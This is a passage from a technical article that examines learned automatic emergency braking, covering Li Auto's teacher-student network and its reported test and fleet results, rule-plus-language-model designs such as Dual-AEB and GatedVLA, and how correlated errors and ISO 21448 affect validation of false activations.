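The listed inputs do not include camera images, lane markings, road edges, or pedal and steering positions. The network can therefore detect that a driver has begun to brake only from the car's deceleration. On a bend, it has to use the car's own turning to determine that a vehicle parked straight ahead is not in its path.

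The three-second history should help with false tracks, because a ghost object often appears suddenly or jumps about. But a child who runs out from behind a parked van also appears suddenly, and the network has to distinguish the two using a few readings. Wang and colleagues list a version that uses more kinds of sensor data as future work.

### A teacher, a student and a billion windows

Li Auto had far more recordings than it could label, so it used semi-supervised learning, which trains a model on a small set of labelled examples and a much larger set of unlabelled ones.

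Analysts labelled 10,000 recorded events, which gave about a million three-second windows. In a fifth of them, the correct answer was to brake. The unlabelled pool held up to a billion windows, mostly of uneventful driving. Training went as follows:

1. A first network learned from the labelled windows alone. Annotators tolerate different amounts of risk, so their labels are least reliable around the moment when braking should start. Where the first network still disagreed with a label near that moment, the researchers removed the label and moved the window to the unlabelled pool. This affected about 70,000 windows.
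2. A second network, the teacher, estimated for each unlabelled window the probability that the car should brake. These estimates served as labels.
3. A simple check compared the estimates with the TTC. If the teacher was more than 90% sure that the car should brake, but the TTC was above ten seconds, the check discarded the label. The teacher also received a penalty for the contradiction.
4. A third network, the student, learned from the human labels and the teacher's remaining labels.
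5. The researchers calculated whether a small training step on the teacher's labels would improve the student's answers on the human-labelled windows. They then adjusted the teacher so that its next labels would help more.

Only the student goes into the car.

The feedback in the last step can make the system worse. A fifth of the labelled windows call for braking, but in ordinary driving almost none do. If the teacher exaggerates danger, the student copies the exaggeration, and the teacher is penalised little when the student is tested on the labelled windows. The next round can then reinforce the error. Chae and colleagues' simulation had a similar imbalance, because half of its pedestrians crossed the road.

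Wang and colleagues give an upper limit on the student's risk on the road. It has three parts: how far the student departs from the labels it received, how often those labels were wrong, and how much of real driving had no accepted label. Discarding doubtful labels reduces the second part but increases the third, so they discard only labels that contradict simple physics. The formula explains this design but guarantees very little, because even in the best version 0.79% of the windows had no accepted label, and an AEB that made wrong decisions at that rate would be useless.

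A billion windows may also cover less driving than it seems. The labelled events yielded about 100 windows each, which suggests that a new window starts at every reading. If the unlabelled windows overlap in the same way, a billion of them cover about 14,000 hours, or 700,000 km at 50 km/h. At the illustrative rate of one emergency per 500,000 km, they would contain one or two real emergencies. They mostly supply varied examples of normal driving, including many moments that look dangerous but turn out not to be.

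### Scoring safety and comfort

The researchers tested each controller on 15-second recorded scenes, using a set of 2,000 accidents and a set of 6,000 safe scenes that might mislead an AEB, such as one where a road user starts to cross and then stops. The car follows its recorded path until the controller triggers, and from then on a model of its brakes calculates its speed.

For an accident, the safety score is:

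100 if there is no collision, otherwise 100 × (speed at trigger − speed at impact) ÷ speed at trigger

For a safe scene, the comfort score is:

100 if the controller never triggers, otherwise 100 × lowest speed after trigger ÷ speed at trigger

If a car approaches a stopped van at 60 km/h and the controller triggers, but the car still hits the van at 24 km/h, it has lost 36 of its 60 km/h, so the safety score is 60. If the controller triggers at the same speed for a cyclist who was going to stop at the junction, and the car slows to 45 km/h before releasing the brakes, it has kept 45 of its 60 km/h, so the comfort score is 75. A complete stop would have scored zero. The published figures are averages over all the scenes in a set.

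The safety score measures the percentage reduction in speed, so slowing from 100 to 50 km/h scores the same 50 points as slowing from 20 to 10 km/h, although an impact at 50 km/h can kill a pedestrian and one at 10 km/h rarely will. The comfort score combines how often the controller brakes with how hard. The rule's comfort score of 96.23 means that its braking reduced the car's speed by an average of 3.77% per scene, which could come from a complete stop in 226 of the 6,000 scenes or from losing a fifth of the speed in about 1,130 of them.

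### Learned versions that braked more than the rule

All the learned versions in the table below used 100 million unlabelled windows, except the supervised one, which used only the human labels. The last column is 100 minus the comfort score.

| Controller | Safety | Comfort | Average speed lost in safe scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production rule | 47.51 | 96.23 | 3.77% |
| Supervised network | 47.90 | 92.70 | 7.30% |
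| Self-training | 58.77 | 89.23 | 10.77% |
| Noisy Student | 62.39 | 85.73 | 14.27% |
| Teacher with feedback, no safeguards | 62.43 | 81.72 | 18.28% |
| Full method | 67.80 | 97.67 | 2.33% |

A network trained only on labelled events was barely safer than the rule and lost nearly twice as much speed in safe scenes. Self-training, in which a network labels the unlabelled events and then learns from its own labels, improved safety but further increased needless braking. Noisy Student, which trains the network on deliberately distorted examples, increased both further. The version with feedback but no safeguards lost almost five times as much speed in safe scenes as the rule.

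Li Auto's four simpler versions all improved safety but braked needlessly more often, much as happens when an engineer raises a time-to-collision (TTC) threshold. Taken alone, they would suggest that the industry's warning that earlier braking brings more false activations also applies to learned controllers.

Compared with the rule, the full method cut the speed lost in safe scenes by 38% and the average share of speed remaining at impact by 39%. Moving the rule's threshold could not close the gap, because it would raise one of these measures and lower the other. The learned network therefore had a better decision boundary in these scenes.

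The networks scored in the table learned from 100 million windows, while the version in customers' cars learned from a billion. As the pool grew from a million windows to a billion, the safety score rose steadily and comfort stayed high. Every network trained for the same 200,000 steps, so the gain came from more varied driving, not from more training. If each batch of 16,384 windows came entirely from the pool, a network would have seen each window about 3,300 times in the smallest pool and about three times in the largest.

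### A TTC rule inside the training

The researchers added the safeguards one at a time to find out which of them stopped the needless braking.

| Safeguards added to the teacher with feedback | Safety | Comfort |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.43 | 81.72 |
| Ambiguous labels moved to the unlabelled pool | 64.72 | 95.85 |
| TTC check discards labels | 63.30 | 96.38 |
| TTC check penalises the teacher | 64.36 | 96.69 |
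| Both uses of the TTC check | 66.71 | 97.16 |
| All safeguards | 67.80 | 97.67 |
| All safeguards, but no feedback from the student | 65.91 | 93.83 |

Every version that beat the rule's comfort score of 96.23 used the TTC check in training. The version without feedback also used it but scored only 93.83, so the check was not enough by itself. Handling ambiguous labels also removed most of the needless braking, without any rule about TTC. The researchers appear to report one training run per version, so differences of a point or less between neighbouring rows may be due to chance.

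The check is a very loose hand-written rule. At 50 km/h, a stationary object with a TTC of ten seconds is 139 metres away, far beyond the point where any AEB would act. The rule only identifies some plainly safe scenes for the teacher and doesn't specify when to brake. Even so, it raised comfort by about 15 points without reducing safety. Much of the unsafeguarded network's needless braking must therefore have come from gross errors, which Wang and colleagues call "risk hallucinations", rather than from borderline judgements.

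A TTC check could also pass on the weaknesses of TTC. When a car ahead starts to brake hard, the TTC is infinite at first, so the check would treat an early warning as an error. But the delay is short. In the earlier example of two cars 15 metres apart, the TTC falls below ten seconds after about 0.2 seconds, and the rear car has 1.3 seconds to start braking.

Removing ambiguous labels can also remove correct ones. The method treats a label as unreliable if the first network disagrees with it, but the network also disagrees with correct labels in unusual situations. A rare emergency that an analyst labelled correctly may therefore lose its label and get a new one from the teacher. Moving windows with ambiguous labels to the pool worked better than deleting them, which left comfort at 93.85, but neither result shows how many of the 70,000 were hard cases with correct labels.

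### What the replayed scenes favour

Other road users in the simulation repeat their recorded movements whatever the car does. This matters little when the obstacle is a stationary van, but a pedestrian who would have jumped back keeps walking, and the driver behind does not respond when the car brakes. The comfort score therefore measures only how a needless stop changes the car's speed, not the risk of a rear-end collision.

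The choice of accidents may also bias the comparison against the rule-based AEB. If the recordings came from Li Auto's own cars, those cars probably had the rule-based AEB when they crashed. The accident set would then leave out emergencies in which that system prevented a collision, but could include any of its failures. This would favor a different controller even if it were no better overall. The company could correct for this by adding emergencies in which the rule-based system stopped the car in time.

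The 6,000 safe scenes total 25 hours and were chosen because they were misleading, so they are good for comparing controllers but cannot give a rate of needless braking in everyday use. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025), which tests systems that watch for collisions in the plans of self-driving cars, makes the same point about its own 50 minutes of test driving. The number of false alarms per hour is what matters in operation, and measuring even a rate of one an hour takes much longer recordings.

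### Ten million kilometres without the brakes

Li Auto ran the network in shadow mode for the first 10 million km in customers' cars. The cars recorded each decision to brake but did not act on it. Analysts reviewed every trigger, and the company's AEB specialists checked each one independently. They counted more than 100 valid triggers for each false one.

The ratio does not show how often the cars triggered. A controller with 100 valid triggers and one false one in 10 million km has the same ratio as one with 1,000 and ten, but the second brakes needlessly ten times as often. A later report allows a rough estimate. The Chinese car blogger 撩车侠 (2026) wrote in June, in *理想汽车两项主动安全技术获国际会议认可，已避免20万次事故*, that Li Auto's system had avoided more than 200,000 potential accidents in over 8 billion km, or one every 40,000 km. If each valid trigger counts as an avoided accident, the shadow run would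 have produced about 250 valid triggers and at most two false ones. About one false activation in 5 million km would be an excellent record, but a count of two is too small to establish a rate.

The closest comparable figure for the rule comes from about 100,000 triggers that Hao and colleagues collected from Li Auto's cars. True, false and delayed triggers occurred in a ratio of about 50 to 1 to 1. A delayed trigger is one that comes too late to leave a safe stopping distance. The collection is probably fairly representative, since the ratio fits their statement that false and delayed triggers together make up less than 5% of the daily total. On this evidence, about 2% of the rule's triggers were false, compared with less than 1% of the network's.

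The comparison depends heavily on the labels. Hao and colleagues estimate that around 1% of the triggers analysts labelled true were false or delayed, and Li Auto's ratio of true to false triggers implies that at most 1% were false. If reviewers of the shadow run made mistakes at the same rate, all involving false triggers, two or three more of the 250 triggers would be false. Li Auto's ratio would then drop to about 55 to 1, and the same correction would reduce the rule's ratio to about 33 to 1. The independent second check should have caught some of these errors, though all the reviewers worked for Li Auto.

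A bigger uncertainty is what the reviewers counted as valid. They had only two categories, so they had to put nuisance activations in one or the other. Raters in Betschinske and Peters' study often disagreed about whether braking was justified, so these reviewers may have judged generously or strictly.

Li Auto seems to count avoided collisions generously. According to Pandaily's *Li Auto Surpasses 1.5 Million Cumulative Deliveries*, the company said in December 2025 that its AEB had avoided 2.61 million collisions, 20,000 of them severe. Li Auto reported in a filing that it had delivered 1,540,215 cars by the end of that year, which works out to 1.7 avoided collisions per car. At the American rate of rear-end collisions, the same fleet would have had about 34,000 in four years. Chinese city traffic is different, and braking at parking speed prevents many scrapes that never reach official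 records. But the company's figure is more than 70 times higher, so drivers would very likely have avoided most of these collisions themselves.

Li Auto could have settled much of this with its shadow-mode recordings, which show what happened after each trigger without the network controlling the brakes. It could have counted how many valid triggers ended in a collision, how many in hard braking by the driver or the existing AEB, and how many in neither. Triggers in the last group would mostly be nuisance activations. The company could also have searched for collisions in which the network did not trigger, which a review of triggers cannot find.

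### A billion kilometres with the brakes connected

After the shadow run, Li Auto let the network control the brakes in hundreds of thousands of cars. Over six months and more than a billion kilometres, the distance driven per accident was 35% longer than with the rule alone, or about 26% fewer accidents per kilometre.

Li Auto counted accidents from customers' reports and from impact sensors in the car body. This is a sensible measure because it does not depend on anyone's opinion of whether the system was right to brake. If a needless stop caused another car to hit the Li Auto from behind, the impact should count against the network.

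Wang and colleagues give no accident numbers, citing a compliance review. A billion kilometres should include thousands of impacts, so random variation is probably a smaller problem than the unclear baseline. They do not say whether the baseline is the same cars at an earlier date or different cars in the same months. The network runs on two Nvidia chips, Orin and Thor. Cars with other hardware may have older sensors and different owners, so comparing against them would mix the effect of the network with those differences.

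A comparison over time also has problems, because carmakers rarely change one thing at a time. In July 2024, Li Auto announced automatic emergency steering, low-speed AEB in all directions and a new navigation function together, according to Huanqiu's *理想汽车宣布7月内全量推送无图NOA,发布全新自动驾驶技术架构* (2024). Each of these features can change the number of accidents. Any similar update during the six months, or a different season, would affect the 35%.

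The effect is also surprisingly large. Replacing one AEB with another seems to have prevented about a quarter of crashes here, while having AEB at all seems to prevent about a sixth in the United States. The network may handle many collisions that the older American systems did not, such as those with pedestrians and cyclists or at junctions, and Chinese cities may have more of them. Li Auto may also have counted only the kinds of accident that AEB could affect. If neither explanation holds, something besides the network probably contributed.

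Li Auto could remove most of these doubts with data it should already have. It sends new software to its cars in stages, so for some weeks similar cars with and without the network must have driven the same roads. Comparing the two groups would separate the network's effect from the effects of season and other updates.

Wang and colleagues also report no false-activation figure for the billion km driven after the network could brake. The ratio of 100 to 1 describes the 10 million km before that. Li Auto must have collected about a hundred times as much evidence over the following billion, including complaints from drivers whose cars had stopped for no reason.

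### Whether rules still run in the car

Wang and colleagues compare their network with a "rule-only" baseline, which could mean that the old system used only rules or that the new one combines rules with the network. They do not describe what happens between the network's output and the brakes.

How the car combines the rules and the network affects how to read every result. If it brakes when either one triggers, it will miss fewer emergencies than the network alone but will also have the false activations of both. The comfort score of 97.67 would then be too high for the system that customers drive. If both must agree, or if the network acts only when some simple condition holds, false activations will be rarer than in the simulation, and the rules will account for part of the 100-to-1 ratio.

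Some of the published figures suggest extra conditions. With all safeguards, the teacher still confidently called for braking in a plainly safe scene in one window out of 100,000. At 20 windows a second, that would be once every 83 minutes of driving, whereas the shadow run had a false trigger perhaps once in millions of kilometres. This is only weak evidence, because the student never learned from those labels and the threshold in the car may be higher. Training also seems to include a filter that Wang and colleagues do not mention. By their formulas, the share of accepted labels should be 100% minus the share of contradictions, or 99.999%, but they report 99.21%.

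A carmaker would not usually leave such a network without limits. The driver must be able to interrupt the braking, for example, but the network's listed inputs do not include pedal or steering positions, so another part of the car presumably handles this.

### Keeping up with new errors

Improving a learned controller requires finding its errors among thousands of correct activations every day. Hao and colleagues built a second network to do this. It receives a similar record of movement, centred on the moment of braking, plus the driver's pedal and steering inputs, and classifies each activation as true, false or delayed. It can be more accurate than a braking controller because its input includes what happened afterwards.

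The system collects new events each night and classifies them within an hour. Analysts now review only the suspicious ones, fewer than 100 of the thousands of events each day. Li Auto set the system to find 90% of the false triggers. At that setting, about 60% of the events it flagged as false were false, compared with 46% for a basic network. The company also reports that it finds 80% more false and delayed triggers than before.

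Mislabelled examples were the main difficulty here too, but Hao and colleagues treated them more carefully than Wang and colleagues did. Hao's team deliberately labelled some false and delayed triggers "true" and tracked the network's predictions on them during training. Those predictions stayed uncertain, whereas the network gradually learned examples that were merely difficult. The team then removed real examples that showed the same pattern as the planted errors, about 0.75% of those labelled true.

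Because false and delayed triggers are rare, Li Auto's researchers also created artificial examples. They made false triggers by shifting the target sideways by a car's width or deleting it, and delayed triggers by moving the target closer. Equal numbers of real and artificial examples worked best, and adding more artificial ones made the results slightly worse.

One important failure was too hard to imitate: the tracker sometimes loses an object and finds it again under a new identity. Li Auto's AEB checks how long it has tracked an object before braking for it, so a new identity resets that time and delays the braking. Uber's software in Tempe had a similar fault when it discarded the woman's past positions. A learned braking model that relies on three seconds of history probably has the same problem, because the tracker splits one pedestrian's long history into two short ones.

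The classifier also needs regular retraining because Li Auto often updates its perception software, and each update slightly changes the tracks. Without retraining, its performance dropped by 1.5% in three to four months, while retraining every quarter brought gains of 2% to 3%. The braking network takes similar tracks as input, so an improvement in object detection could make its braking worse until engineers retrain it. A TTC rule is less affected by updates because distance and closing speed keep the same meaning, although its thresholds may also need adjusting.

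### Other carmakers' learned brakes

Wang and colleagues call their network the first learned AEB in mass production, but the Chinese carmaker NIO made a similar claim two years earlier. CnEVPost's *Nio Brings Enhanced AEB Function Based on End-to-end Tech to Its Cars* (2024) reports that NIO began sending out the new AEB on 11 July 2024. NIO described it as the industry's first to use "end-to-end" technology and said it reduced collisions by learning from human driving.

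Which company was first depends on what NIO's network does. "End-to-end" usually means that one network turns sensor data into a driving decision, which would make both perception and decision-making learned. But Moomoo's *NIO Advances Vehicle Safety With AI-Enhanced Automatic Emergency Braking And Navigation Features* describes the function as fine-tuned with artificial intelligence, which would also fit a hand-written rule with learned adjustments. In a notice quoted in cls.cn's *The industry's first end-to-end architecture AEB is officially launched*, NIO promises a response to more unexpected situations but gives no test results.

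Recordings of human drivers are also poorly suited to teaching emergency braking, because ordinary driving contains very few emergencies, and in those the driver has often reacted too late. Li Auto's labelled events train the network on what the car should have done rather than on what the driver did.

NIO later reported that AEB, obstacle warnings and automatic emergency steering together helped drivers avoid risks more than 330,000 times in May, according to Gasgoo's *NIO Smart Assisted Driving Usage Mileage Nearly 200 Million km in May* (2026). The total combines warnings with interventions, so it doesn't show how often the cars braked or how often braking was warranted.

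BYD, another Chinese carmaker, advertises reinforcement learning for its God's Eye 5.0 driver-assistance system, launched in January 2026. According to a broker's report by Soochow Securities (2026), the system's AEB can stop for a stationary car in a tunnel from up to 135 km/h. The reinforcement learning may apply only to ordinary assisted driving, so this does not establish that a network makes the emergency decision. At 135 km/h, a car that brakes at 9 m/s² must start braking 78 metres, or 2.1 seconds, before the obstacle, when an attentive driver would still have more than a second left to swerve. The advertised top speed indicates how well the car avoids missed activations, but BYD would need a separate figure for how often it brakes when the driver was about to change lanes.

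## Rules and large models working together

Li Auto used a hand-written time-to-collision (TTC) check to filter its network's training labels, but has not said whether rules also limit the network in the car. Two other designs explicitly split the braking decision between rules and a large model. In Dual-AEB, a rule reacts first and a language model can override it. In GatedVLA, a large model drives and a rule can slow the car. The evidence for both comes almost entirely from simulation and recorded video.

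### A language model that reviews the rule's decision

In *Dual-AEB*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) wanted emergency braking to use clues that a list of detected objects leaves out. For example, a detector may mistake a face in an advertisement on the side of a lorry for a pedestrian. When a parked or waiting car hides a pedestrian, the car's brake lights may be the only sign of danger.

The rule receives the detected objects and the planned path from a separate driving model. It predicts how everyone will move over the next three seconds, in steps of 0.2 seconds, and calls for braking if it finds a collision or if the TTC falls below a threshold. The system then turns this decision into a sentence, such as a warning of a collision with the black vehicle on the left in 1.2 seconds, and sends it to a multimodal language model, which takes images as well as text.

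The language model describes the scene, lists the critical objects with their positions and likely intentions, and chooses between normal driving, an early warning and emergency braking. A small additional network converts the result into a braking signal between 0 and 1. The language model can confirm or change the rule's decision. Half of the training examples contained a wrong initial decision, to keep the model from simply copying the rule. In the closed-loop tests, the system queried the model every 2.5 seconds and relied on the rule alone in between.

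The training data came from MM-AU, which contains dashcam videos of real accidents (about 120,000 samples), and Bench2Drive, which contains scenarios in the CARLA simulator (about 133,000). A third of the samples required emergency braking. On MM-AU, a version with a small language model recognised 73.8% of the emergencies, and 72.9% of its braking decisions were correct. A baseline built on an ordinary object detector scored 39.0% and 26.6%.

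Given the mix of samples, these figures mean the language model also called for braking in about 14% of the cases that didn't need it. Many of those cases were hard, since they included moments that deserved a warning but not braking. Even so, a car could not use a model with that error rate as its only trigger for braking.

Zhang and colleagues added emergency braking to two learned driving models, VAD and UniAD, for the closed-loop tests. The table shows the models' collision rates, which appear to be per 100 scenarios.

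| Emergency braking | With VAD | With UniAD |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.2 | 87.1 |
| Rule alone | 56.4 | 74.5 |
| Language model alone | 53.4 | 71.7 |
| Both | 50.9 | 69.0 |

Adding the language model to the rule cut collisions by a further 10% with the driving model VAD and 7% with UniAD. Vetoing the rule's braking would hardly have reduced collisions, so the language model must also have triggered braking when the rule had not. VAD and UniAD completed only about one scenario in ten, with or without Dual-AEB, so they left many more collisions to prevent than a competent driver would.

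The closed-loop results include no count of needless braking, although preventing it was half the purpose. The evidence that the model ignores faces in advertisements consists of individual examples from the researchers' own recordings.

### Waiting for the answer

A veto has to arrive before the car must brake. After optimisation, the full answer took an average of 0.96 seconds on an Nvidia A100, a data-centre processor, and 4.86 seconds on a Jetson Orin, a small computer that fits in a vehicle. A car at 50 km/h travels 67 metres in 4.86 seconds. A shorter version without the descriptions took 0.31 seconds on the A100 and 1.21 seconds on the Orin. Zhang and colleagues do not report the shorter version's accuracy, and in their tests of the full version, describing the critical objects brought the largest improvement.

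If the rule triggers for a stationary car at 50 km/h and a TTC of 1.6 seconds, and the car waits 1.21 seconds for the model to confirm the hazard, only 5.4 metres remain. With full braking, the car still hits the obstacle at 35 km/h. Without the wait, it would have stopped more than 11 metres short. The car could instead brake at once and release the brakes if the model does not confirm the hazard, but by then it would have lost 39 km/h, enough to endanger a car following closely.

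A single response may take longer than the published average response times, which fell from 8.10 seconds to 1.55 and 0.80 as the interval between calls rose from 0.5 to 2.5 and 5 seconds. The time for one response should not depend on how often the system calls the model, so the averages probably include periods when the model was idle. The simulator must also have paused during the calculations, because a model that needs eight seconds cannot respond every half second. The collision rates therefore probably leave out the effect of the delay.

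Later systems reduce the wait for a large model's answer in different ways. *FASIONAD++* (2025) uses a fast network for routine driving and calls a vision-language model only in risky or uncertain scenes. This saves computing time, but the calls come when the car has the least time to wait. Cheng, Zhou and colleagues (2025) have a large model judge a sparse sample of scenes and train a small classifier to reproduce its judgements in real time. The classifier is meant for situations that are hard to describe in rules, such as a stopped school bus or a police officer's gestures, but it can also learn the large model's mistakes.

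*Observe Before You Alert* (2026) uses a vision-language model only to warn the driver. The model chooses between staying silent, continuing to observe and sounding an alert, so a false alarm does not stop the car. *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World* (2026) avoids such models in its safety layer because they may be slow and may "hallucinate", or report things that are not there. The layer instead plans with a structured store of facts about the scene, which makes the driving less human-like.

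### A rule that guards a learned driver

*GatedVLA with Camera-Based Emergency Braking* describes an entry in NVIDIA's *AlpaSim E2E Closed Loop Challenge* (2026), a competition in which learned models drive through reconstructions of recorded trips. A run scores zero if the car causes a collision, leaves the road or strays more than four metres from the recorded path.

GatedVLA's driving model combines a vision-language model with a network that plans the next 2.5 seconds of acceleration and steering, updating the plan every half second. When the model ran without the braking rule, its last plan before the crash included no slowing down in 64% of frontal collisions.

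The rule uses the same front camera but has its own learned detector, which draws rectangles around vehicles and people. Hand-written code projects the lower edges of the rectangles onto the road, picks the nearest object in a corridor along the planned path and estimates the closing speed from the last second of distances. It then calculates how hard the car must brake to stop 2.5 metres short, allowing 0.4 seconds for delay:

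required deceleration = closing speed² ÷ (2 × (distance − 2.5 − 0.4 × closing speed))

The final version slows the car if the result exceeds 3 m/s². At 50 km/h, it would start to brake for a stationary car 40 metres away, at a TTC of 2.9 seconds. Production AEB typically brakes only one or two seconds before the crash, so this rule has many more chances to brake needlessly.

The first settings were even more sensitive. The rule triggered at 2 m/s², and its corridor extended 1.6 metres to each side of the planned path. With these settings, the rule caught 38 of 41 frontal collisions in replays but also braked in 29 of 46 clean runs, mostly because the rectangles around cars parked at the kerb reached into the corridor.

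The designers narrowed the corridor to 1.3 metres on each side and used only the middle 40% of each rectangle's lower edge. The table compares this with other settings that also trigger at 3 m/s², counting only braking that noticeably shortened the planned path.

| Corridor, each side | Part of lower edge used | Collisions caught at least 1 s ahead (of 41) | Clean runs with braking (of 62) | Camera frames with braking in clean runs |
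|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 m | All | 36 | 38 | 769 |
| 1.45 m | Middle 70% | 34 | 24 | 268 |
| 1.3 m | Middle 70% | 32 | 22 | 227 |
| 1.6 m | Middle 40% | 31 | 22 | 214 |
| 1.3 m (chosen) | Middle 40% | 29 | 19 | 164 |

With the chosen settings, the rule still braked in almost a third of the clean runs. Some of that braking may have been sensible, since a run can be clean because the car slowed for someone. The designers chose the settings on the same 150 scenes they later used for testing, so the rule may do worse on new ones.

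In closed-loop simulation, the rule cut the number of scenes with an at-fault collision from 34 to 11, averaged over two rounds. Scenes in which another vehicle hit the car from behind rose from 15 to 24. The competition does not count these as the car's fault, so its scoring favours early braking. The increase may exaggerate the danger on real roads, however. *Guarded Latent TransFuser with a Risk-Aware Decision Layer* (Shu, Hong and Guo, 2026) describes the following vehicles in the same simulator as replayed recordings, which cannot brake for the car in front.

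### The collisions that remained

Twelve scenes in the first round still ended in an at-fault collision. In two, the other vehicle came from the side or from behind. Two were low-speed contacts in which the estimated distance stuck at about 4.4 metres, possibly because the bonnet hid the other car's wheels. In two more, the rule braked too late or did not quite stop the car. The other six involved obstacles about two metres to one side, which entered the corridor too late or not at all.

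Those six are difficult because of their geometry. Suppose another car is 1.8 metres wide and its centre is two metres from the planned path. Its near side is then 1.1 metres from the path, about twenty centimetres from the side of a car of the same width following the path, so a small steering error is enough for contact. But the middle 40% of the other car's lower edge begins 1.64 metres from the path, outside the corridor.

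Widening the corridor to 1.6 metres would still miss this car. In the replays, that change caught two more collisions at least a second ahead, but the rule also braked in three more clean runs and in 30% more frames. Using the whole lower edge as well caught seven more collisions than the chosen settings, but doubled the number of clean runs with braking and multiplied the frames by almost five. (That version also acted on fewer readings, which explains part of the increase.)

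With the whole edge and a corridor of two metres on each side, the rule would have detected most of the six obstacles earlier. The designers give no false-alarm count for that version, but it would probably be higher than at 1.6 metres. A car parked half a metre from the driving car's side would be well inside the corridor, although it poses no danger. To distinguish a gap of twenty centimetres from one of fifty, the rule needs a more accurate estimate of where the other car's side is or where its own car will go.

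### Combining two triggers

As with combining camera and radar, the effect of a second judgement depends on whether both must agree before the car brakes. Suppose a rule and a model each face 100 real emergencies and 10,000 harmless situations that look somewhat dangerous. The rule misses 10 emergencies and brakes in 200 harmless situations, while the model misses 20 and brakes in 500. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so the model is no more likely to be wrong when the rule is wrong.

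| Arrangement | Missed activations (of 100) | False activations (of 10,000) | Must the car wait for the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rule can always brake, and the model has no say | 10 | 200 | No |
| The rule triggers, and the model can veto | 28 | 10 | Yes |
| The model proposes braking, and the rule must approve | 28 | 10 | Yes |
| Either one can trigger alone | 2 | 690 | No, if the rule triggers |

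If the model can veto the rule, the car brakes in 72 of the 90 emergencies that the rule catches, so it misses 28 of the 100 in total. The model approves 5% of the rule's 200 false activations, which leaves 10. If either system can trigger braking, the car misses only the emergencies that both miss, which are 2 of the rule's 10 misses. The two systems' false activations add up to 700, but 10 of these are shared, so the car brakes falsely 690 times.

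Engineers can partly offset the misses a veto causes by making the rule trigger earlier, since the model will cancel most of the extra false alarms. But however early the rule triggers, the car will still miss the 20 emergencies that the model does not recognise. Triggering earlier would also give a slow model more time to answer.

The car brakes in the same cases whether the model proposes braking and a rule can veto it, or a rule proposes and the model can veto, because both must agree. But a model that proposes braking must watch the road continuously, while a rule can check its proposals almost instantly. A small network like Li Auto's can watch continuously, but Dual-AEB's language model is too slow.

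The totals change if the model proposes a driving plan and the rule rejects dangerous ones. A collision then requires both a bad plan and a failed check, so the arithmetic resembles letting either system trigger the brakes. *AXE* (Lim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), another entry in the AlpaSim competition, scores 8,192 possible paths and penalises those that would leave the road or hit a detected object. The idea is older than large driving models. *Patronus* (2026) describes the Simplex architecture, in which a simple, verified controller supervises a complex one and takes over when needed.

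A stricter veto can prevent more false alarms but also block braking for more real obstacles. *Radar-Guided Camera Verification for Automatic Emergency Braking* (Akula, Kandhasamy and Ganesan, 2026) describes a golf cart fitted with a radar that proposes obstacles and a camera that confirms them. The camera check involves no learning. It approves braking if pixels on sharp edges make up at least 2.5% of the image area where the radar reports an object. In a labelled sample, it approved 158 of 159 real obstacles but also 80 of 158 places with no obstacle. Raising the threshold to 8% cut the wrong approvals to 24, but the check then rejected 29 real obstacles.

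The cart braked in all 33 staged emergencies, but also in all three tests with an object beside its path. The camera could not have prevented those three false activations, because the objects were real and the check does not test whether an object is in the cart's path.

### When both rely on the same perception

Assuming independent errors is optimistic for most of these designs, because the rule and the model often use the same detections. Suppose that in the example both depend on one detector that misses the object in 8 of the 100 emergencies and reports a convincing ghost object in 150 of the harmless situations. The rule and the model each make as many errors as before, but many now coincide. Letting either one trigger braking leaves about 8 misses instead of 2, which is hardly better than the rule alone. Using a veto leaves about 152 false activations instead of 10.

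Shu and colleagues measured such an overlap for cars leaving the road. Their planner predicts a map of its surroundings from camera images, and a hand-written guard moves any plan that leaves the road on that map. The guard acted in only 27 of 113 cases where the car left the road, because the map usually did not show the edge that the plan crossed. They therefore retrained part of the planner using the true road edge from detailed maps. The hand-written safeguards had reduced scenes with an off-road exit or at-fault collision from 103 to 90, and the first retrained version reduced them to 57. Lim and colleagues acknowledge the same weakness in their filter, which lets through a path towards any object that the model's perception has missed.

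The results for Dual-AEB also suggest that the rule and the language model fail in some of the same cases. With VAD, 80% of the collisions remained with the rule alone and 76% with the language model alone. If their failures were independent, 61% would have remained with both, or about 43 collisions per 100 scenarios, but the measured rate was 50.9. With UniAD, the same calculation gives 61 collisions per 100 scenarios, but the measured rate was 69.0. Shared perception is only one possible cause. The language model could also cancel correct braking, and braking cannot prevent some collisions, such as those in which another car hits the side.

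In Dual-AEB, the rule depends on objects detected by the driving model, while the language model uses the camera images directly. But the language model also receives the rule's decision, which can lead it to repeat the rule's mistakes. GatedVLA's rule has its own detector but shares a camera with the driving model, so a low sun could blind both.

A rule that relies on the model's perception can still prevent a collision when the model detects an object but drives towards it anyway. *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (2026) adds five formulas to a learned driving model, each of which uses the model's own scene signals to limit the throttle, brakes or steering. The formulas reduced safety-critical collisions by up to 53% without retraining, so many of the model's failures must have come from poor decisions rather than missed detections.

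Two systems with separate sensors are less likely to make errors at the same time. *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* describes a backup brake with its own computer and its own laser scanner, mounted low at the front to cover a zone close to the vehicle that the main scanner on the roof can miss. The backup takes only the planned path from the main system, but an error in that path could still make it monitor the wrong strip of road. It can brake without the main system's approval, so the main system cannot block its false alarms.

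## How much driving it takes to find the rare cases

Combining a rule with a model can reduce false activations, but a manufacturer still has to show how many remain in ordinary driving. The main guidance is ISO 21448, an international standard from June 2022 for hazards that arise although no component has failed. It applies when a working radar reports a bridge as a stationary car, while an older standard, ISO 26262, applies when the radar breaks down.

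ISO 21448 divides driving scenarios into known and unknown ones, and separates the hazardous from the harmless in each group. If track tests show that a system brakes for steel plates, that scenario is known and hazardous until engineers change the design. A motorway sign that would also trigger the brakes, but that no test car has passed, is unknown and hazardous. Engineers can test a remedy for every known hazard, but they cannot count the unknown ones, so under the standard they set a limit on the remaining risk in advance and then show that the system stays below it.

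The standard leaves much of this open. In *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*, Putze, Westhofen and colleagues (2023) found that the standard never defines "hazardous behaviour", although several of its other definitions depend on that term. They also point out that it allows a manufacturer to evaluate every risk without numbers. The calculations below follow worked examples in the standard's non-binding annexes.

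### How often a car may brake for nothing

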